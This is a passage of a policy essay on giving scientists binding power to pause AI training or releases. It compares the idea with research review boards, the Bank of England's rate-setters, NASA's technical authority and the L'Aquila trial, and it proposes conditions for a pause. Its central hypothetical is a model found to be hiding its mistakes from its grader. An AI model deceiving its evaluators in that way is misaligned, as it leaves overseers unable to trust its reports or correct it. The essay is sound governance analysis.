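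Forbidding a release should require much more evidence than ordering a pause. The finding should concern the version the company wants to release, with its safeguards in place, and a second team should have confirmed it with different tests. Someone should also have checked the training records for an innocent explanation, and the company should have had a chance to reply. If the possible harm is irreversible, the model can stay on hold until these steps are finished. Few evaluators could meet this standard today, which is a reasonable argument against giving them a permanent veto but a poor one against letting them order a pause.

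Apollo's result on Astra was inconclusive, so it falls between these cases. It cannot justify a ban or support a claim that the model is safe. The sensible response is a longer test with deeper access, which a scientist with the power to delay a release by two weeks could insist on.

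## Who holds scientists with binding power to account

Democracies already let appointed experts make decisions that bind other people, under rules about who appoints them, what they may decide and who can reverse their decisions. A scientist who could delay an AI release by two weeks would hold the same kind of power, though critics of such a veto think it should be refused because the people affected could not vote her in or out. The effectiveness of rules for appointed experts can be seen most easily in the boards that approve research on human subjects, the committee that sets British interest rates, and the NASA engineers who can object to a launch.

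### Research review boards

Most federally funded research on people in the United States needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB). The university or hospital appoints its own board, which must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

The board's mandate is narrow. It weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits to them and to knowledge, and checks that they will give informed consent. Under federal rules, it should ignore the long-range effects of applying the results, including effects on public policy. For example, it can refuse a trial of a sedative because the dose is dangerous, but not because it objects to how governments might use the drug.

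No one can override a review board's refusal to approve research. Under eCFR's *Review by institution*, officials of the institution may reject research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. According to HHS, the federal health department, a board must also have authority to suspend research that has caused participants unexpected serious harm. The board must give researchers written reasons for a refusal and a chance to reply, but the federal rules provide no appeal to an outside body. The rules also don't specify the grounds on which an institution may remove a board member, or require boards to publish their minutes.

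HHS supervises the boards and publishes some of the problems it finds. In one case it determined that the members at a board's meetings lacked the expertise to review the research. HHS also lists letters about studies that went ahead without the required approval, including at Boston University Medical Center in 2013 and Bloomsburg University in 2020.

The best-known evidence of inconsistency comes from a 2006 paper by Lee Green and colleagues, who sought approval for the same observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The study qualified for a quick review, but only ten sites gave it one. Another 31 required a full review, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Only 12% of the sites required substantive changes, and two required changes that increased the risk to participants.

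This is good evidence that the boards disagreed, because they all reviewed the same proposal. It is weaker evidence about review boards in general, because it covers one low-risk study in one health system about 20 years ago. Since 2020, federal rules have required most studies run at several American sites to use a single board, which removes much of the problem.

There is much less evidence on the benefits of review boards. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards in 2011 and found none that measured how well the boards protect participants. The injuries that a refusal prevents are harder to count than the days that researchers lose to a review. A scientist who paused AI training would find it hard to defend her record for the same reason.

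Researchers who can choose their board may choose a lenient one. In 2009 congressional investigators reported sending a fake study of a surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, and the third, Coast, approved it unanimously.

### The Bank of England's rate-setters

The British government gave up control of interest rates in May 1997. The Monetary Policy Committee began as an interim body under a letter from the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, and got a statutory basis the following year (Rodgers, 1998, *The Bank of England Act*). According to the Bank of England, five of the committee's nine members are Bank officials and the chancellor appoints the other four from outside.

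The elected government sets the inflation target, now 2%, and the committee decides which interest rate is most likely to achieve it. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to write the chancellor an open letter explaining why.

The current version of the law, in Better Regulation's *Schedule 3 Monetary Policy Committee*, limits outside members to two three-year terms. The original *Schedule 3 Monetary Policy Committee* (1998) let the Bank remove one only with the chancellor's consent, and only for long absence, bankruptcy or being unable or unfit to do the job, not for an unpopular vote. Members who want a second term still have some reason to please the chancellor, who can decline to reappoint them.

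The Treasury also has a reserve power to order the Bank to follow its directions on monetary policy, if the public interest requires it in extreme economic circumstances. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government has used this power, perhaps because a chancellor who did would have to defend it in Parliament while investors watched.

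The committee publishes minutes that show how each member voted, and the 2016 amendment *Monetary Policy Committee* requires it to do so as soon as reasonably practicable after a meeting. The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen studied the published votes and found that outside members dissented more often than the Bank's own officials, usually in favour of lower rates. Outsiders therefore seem to have used their independence, and the public can check this in the voting record.

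The committee's record is mixed. Inflation stayed close to the target for the committee's first decade, but it was also low in many other countries, so the committee cannot take all the credit. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, the highest in about 40 years. Energy prices caused much of the rise, though critics also blamed the committee for raising rates too late. The government removed nobody from the committee, but the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review its forecasting. In 2024 he reported that some of the Bank's key software was out of date.

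Central bankers are held to account mainly by having to explain themselves, with little threat of dismissal. This works fairly well because a separate statistics office publishes inflation figures every month. AI has no comparable figure. A government could tell a scientist to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, but nobody could establish afterwards whether she had.

### NASA's technical authority

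The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing at launch. Investigators found that managers responsible for cost and schedule were also deciding how much risk was acceptable. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, quoted by Warwick in *Flight International*.

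The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to set up an independent engineering authority. In a passage reproduced in *Organizational Structure*, the Board proposed giving it complete control over technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to depart from those requirements. In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the Board asked for a detailed plan before the shuttle flew again, because the care that people take after an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time".

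NASA's first version gave the power to individual experts. The chief engineer issued each expert a warrant for a system, such as the shuttle's engines, or an engineering discipline. They approved or refused waivers, and a central fund paid them so they did not depend on the programmes they judged. But their authority equalled a programme manager's only on questions of human safety, and disputes went up to NASA headquarters.

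This version lasted little more than a year. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the ordinary engineering departments of the agency's centres. The engineers stayed outside the programmes' chain of command, and programme managers still could not change the safety requirements. Griffin's structure had the advantage of keeping the engineers who exercised the authority close to the work, but the centres now had to protect those engineers' independence.

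The new arrangement faced its first serious test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the safety director, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off the tank and destroy the vehicle. Griffin overruled them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006). Harwood (2006) noted in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that the flight was the first shuttle mission with a system NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

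The two men wrote their reasons by hand on the official certificate of flight readiness. But they added that they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait in the space station for rescue (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). O'Connor said he had voted no partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin (Los Angeles Times, *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*). Griffin then defended himself to reporters at length. He accepted that debris might hit the shuttle but did not expect to lose the crew (*NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*).

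When NASA's engineers said no, the decision therefore passed from the programme to one named official, who had to justify himself in public. Discovery returned safely, but one safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right. The shuttle's later record isn't much better evidence. Two of its first 113 flights ended in disaster and none of the last 22 did, but even if the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

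NASA has kept its technical authorities, but their independence is in question again. In February 2026 its outside safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA. The panel wanted the authorities to have assured independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026)). That month the administrator, Jared Isaacman, presented an investigation of the Boeing Starliner flight that had left two astronauts stranded. The technical authorities had existed throughout the Starliner programme. Isaacman considered decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware, Smithsonian Magazine reported.

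In May NASA made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) argued that this would make Kshatriya more objective, because NASA's mission managers would now report directly to Isaacman. But in the same message Isaacman wanted the technical authorities to have "a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals with rigorous impatience", which sounds much like the schedule pressure they exist to resist. He also ordered a review of how to strengthen the authorities while preserving their independence.

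Griffin and Isaacman could both reorganise NASA's system by issuing instructions, whereas a British chancellor would need an Act of Parliament to rewrite the Monetary Policy Committee's powers. An AI company that created a veto in its own safety policy could change it at least as easily as NASA could change its system.

### The L'Aquila trial

Experts can also face severe punishment for decisions they had no power to make. In early 2009 frequent small tremors frightened people in the Italian town of L'Aquila, and a local amateur claimed a larger earthquake was coming. On 31 March a commission of experts met to advise the government.

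A few hours before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had recorded a television interview in which he said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. The interview aired after the meeting, which made this sound like the experts' conclusion, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

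Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. They argued that the 29 victims would have left their homes that night if the reassurances had not persuaded them to stay. Eos describes the charges as inadequate assessment of the risk and false reassurance of the public. The charges did not concern a failure to predict the earthquake, although the case is commonly described that way.

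In October 2012 a court convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, explained the verdict in a 943-page document and faulted them for their "uncritical" part in a "media operation" by the head of Civil Protection (Physics World). The experts' lawyers argued on appeal that their clients could not be held responsible for what De Bernardinis had said. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the seismologists, told the court that he had shown the meeting a map that put L'Aquila in the highest hazard category.

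On 10 November 2014, three appeal judges cleared the six experts. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the deaths but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon (2014)). Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute that Selvaggi had worked for. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015)).

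The courts eventually blamed the official who had made the reassuring statement, but the six experts had faced prison sentences for two years. The Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* recorded warnings from international bodies that such prosecutions could deter scientists from advising governments. A scientist with binding power would be more exposed than the six were, because she could not argue that somebody else had made the decision.

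Complete immunity would still be a mistake. Residents outside the appeal court shouted "shame" and complained that the state had acquitted itself. Bereaved families can reasonably expect someone to answer for a careless reassurance, even if prison is the wrong punishment for an honest error.

### Conditions for pausing a training run

The scientist in the invented case at the start, who finds in week ten of a twenty-week run that a model is hiding its mistakes from its grader, could hold a power to pause under these conditions:

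1. **Mandate.** Before the run begins, a regulator publishes the dangers she may act on and the test results that count as an alarm. She may not stop training over the model's politics, its price or its effect on jobs.
2. **Appointment.** The regulator appoints her for a single term of three years. It can remove her early only for reasons that the law lists, such as incapacity or a hidden conflict of interest.
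3. **Time limit.** A pause ends after 14 days unless the regulator extends it. She cannot order another on the same evidence.
4. **Appeal.** The company can appeal within two days to a panel of technical experts with a judge in the chair, and the panel has a week to decide. Training stays stopped in the meantime.
5. **Override.** One named official can end the pause early, but has to publish signed reasons the same day, leaving out only technical secrets. The scientist can publish a reply.
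6. **Protection from suits.** Nobody can sue or prosecute her for a decision she made in good faith, whether she paused the run or let it continue. Bribery, trading on inside information and knowingly false findings remain punishable.

If she stops the run on a Monday, the company has until Wednesday to appeal, perhaps by arguing that the wording of her tasks provoked the behaviour. The panel then has until the following Wednesday to get the tests repeated with different wording. A mistaken stop delays the run by nine days. If she was right and the official restarts the run anyway, he has to explain publicly why a model that deceives its grader is safe enough to keep training.

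Mistaken pauses would cause fairly short delays on average. Even if a fifth of sound runs were paused by mistake for the full 14 days, the average delay would be under three days in a 20-week run. A company would lose more from a pause if its rivals could keep training, so the rule should apply to all companies.

One appeal panel should serve every company, to avoid the inconsistency that Green and colleagues found. Its published decisions would show scientists at different companies what counts as an alarm. Only one scientist or committee should have the power to stop each run. If three separate evaluators could each stop a run, and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound run would have a 14% chance of being paused unnecessarily.

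The protection from lawsuits matters because a pause could easily cost a company $100 million. If a court could make the scientist pay even 1% of that, she would probably never order a pause. British law protects the Bank of England and its staff from damages over monetary policy unless they act in bad faith. Reviewers without such protection can be sued personally, as happened in 2001, when patients in an Oklahoma cancer trial sued individual members of the review board that had approved it.

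She should also publish every decision to let a run continue, perhaps six months after making it. Otherwise the public would see only her pauses, and she could avoid criticism by never ordering any.

### The democratic objection

Some people would reject even this limited power, partly because a scientist has no special claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk goes further in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), arguing that value judgements also shape the findings, so citizens should be able to question the science itself as well as choose what to do with the results. On this view, a published override comes too late, because the official is responding to a problem the scientist has already defined.

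Defenders of a pause reply that company executives make these judgements now, and the public has even less control over them. Voters cannot remove an AI company's chief executive, and no general rule requires him to publish his reasons for continuing a training run after a worrying test. OpenAI's safety committee keeps its proceedings confidential. A chief executive does answer to directors, shareholders and the courts, but mostly for harm to the company or after the damage is done. A scientist working under the six conditions would have to explain more of her decisions to more people than he does.

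The executive's power also lasts longer. The scientist can only stop a run, and only for two weeks. If the executive wrongly lets a run continue, nothing forces him to reconsider.

This reply is a strong argument for outside control of AI companies, but a weaker one for giving that control to scientists. A minister or regulator could hold the same power, as the federal proposals intend, and would have a better democratic claim to it. But the scientist is already watching the training run and can act the same day, while a minister would first need someone to explain the result. That justifies letting her stop training for a few days, but not letting her decide whether the company may ever resume.

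Pamuk's own remedy, a science court, could help with the remaining objection. In it, experts argue opposing sides of a disputed question before a jury of citizens. The jury could spend several months hearing evidence on which behaviours should trigger a pause and how many false alarms are acceptable, though it could not study a checkpoint in a week. The regulator could then write the jury's verdict into the scientist's mandate before the next run began.
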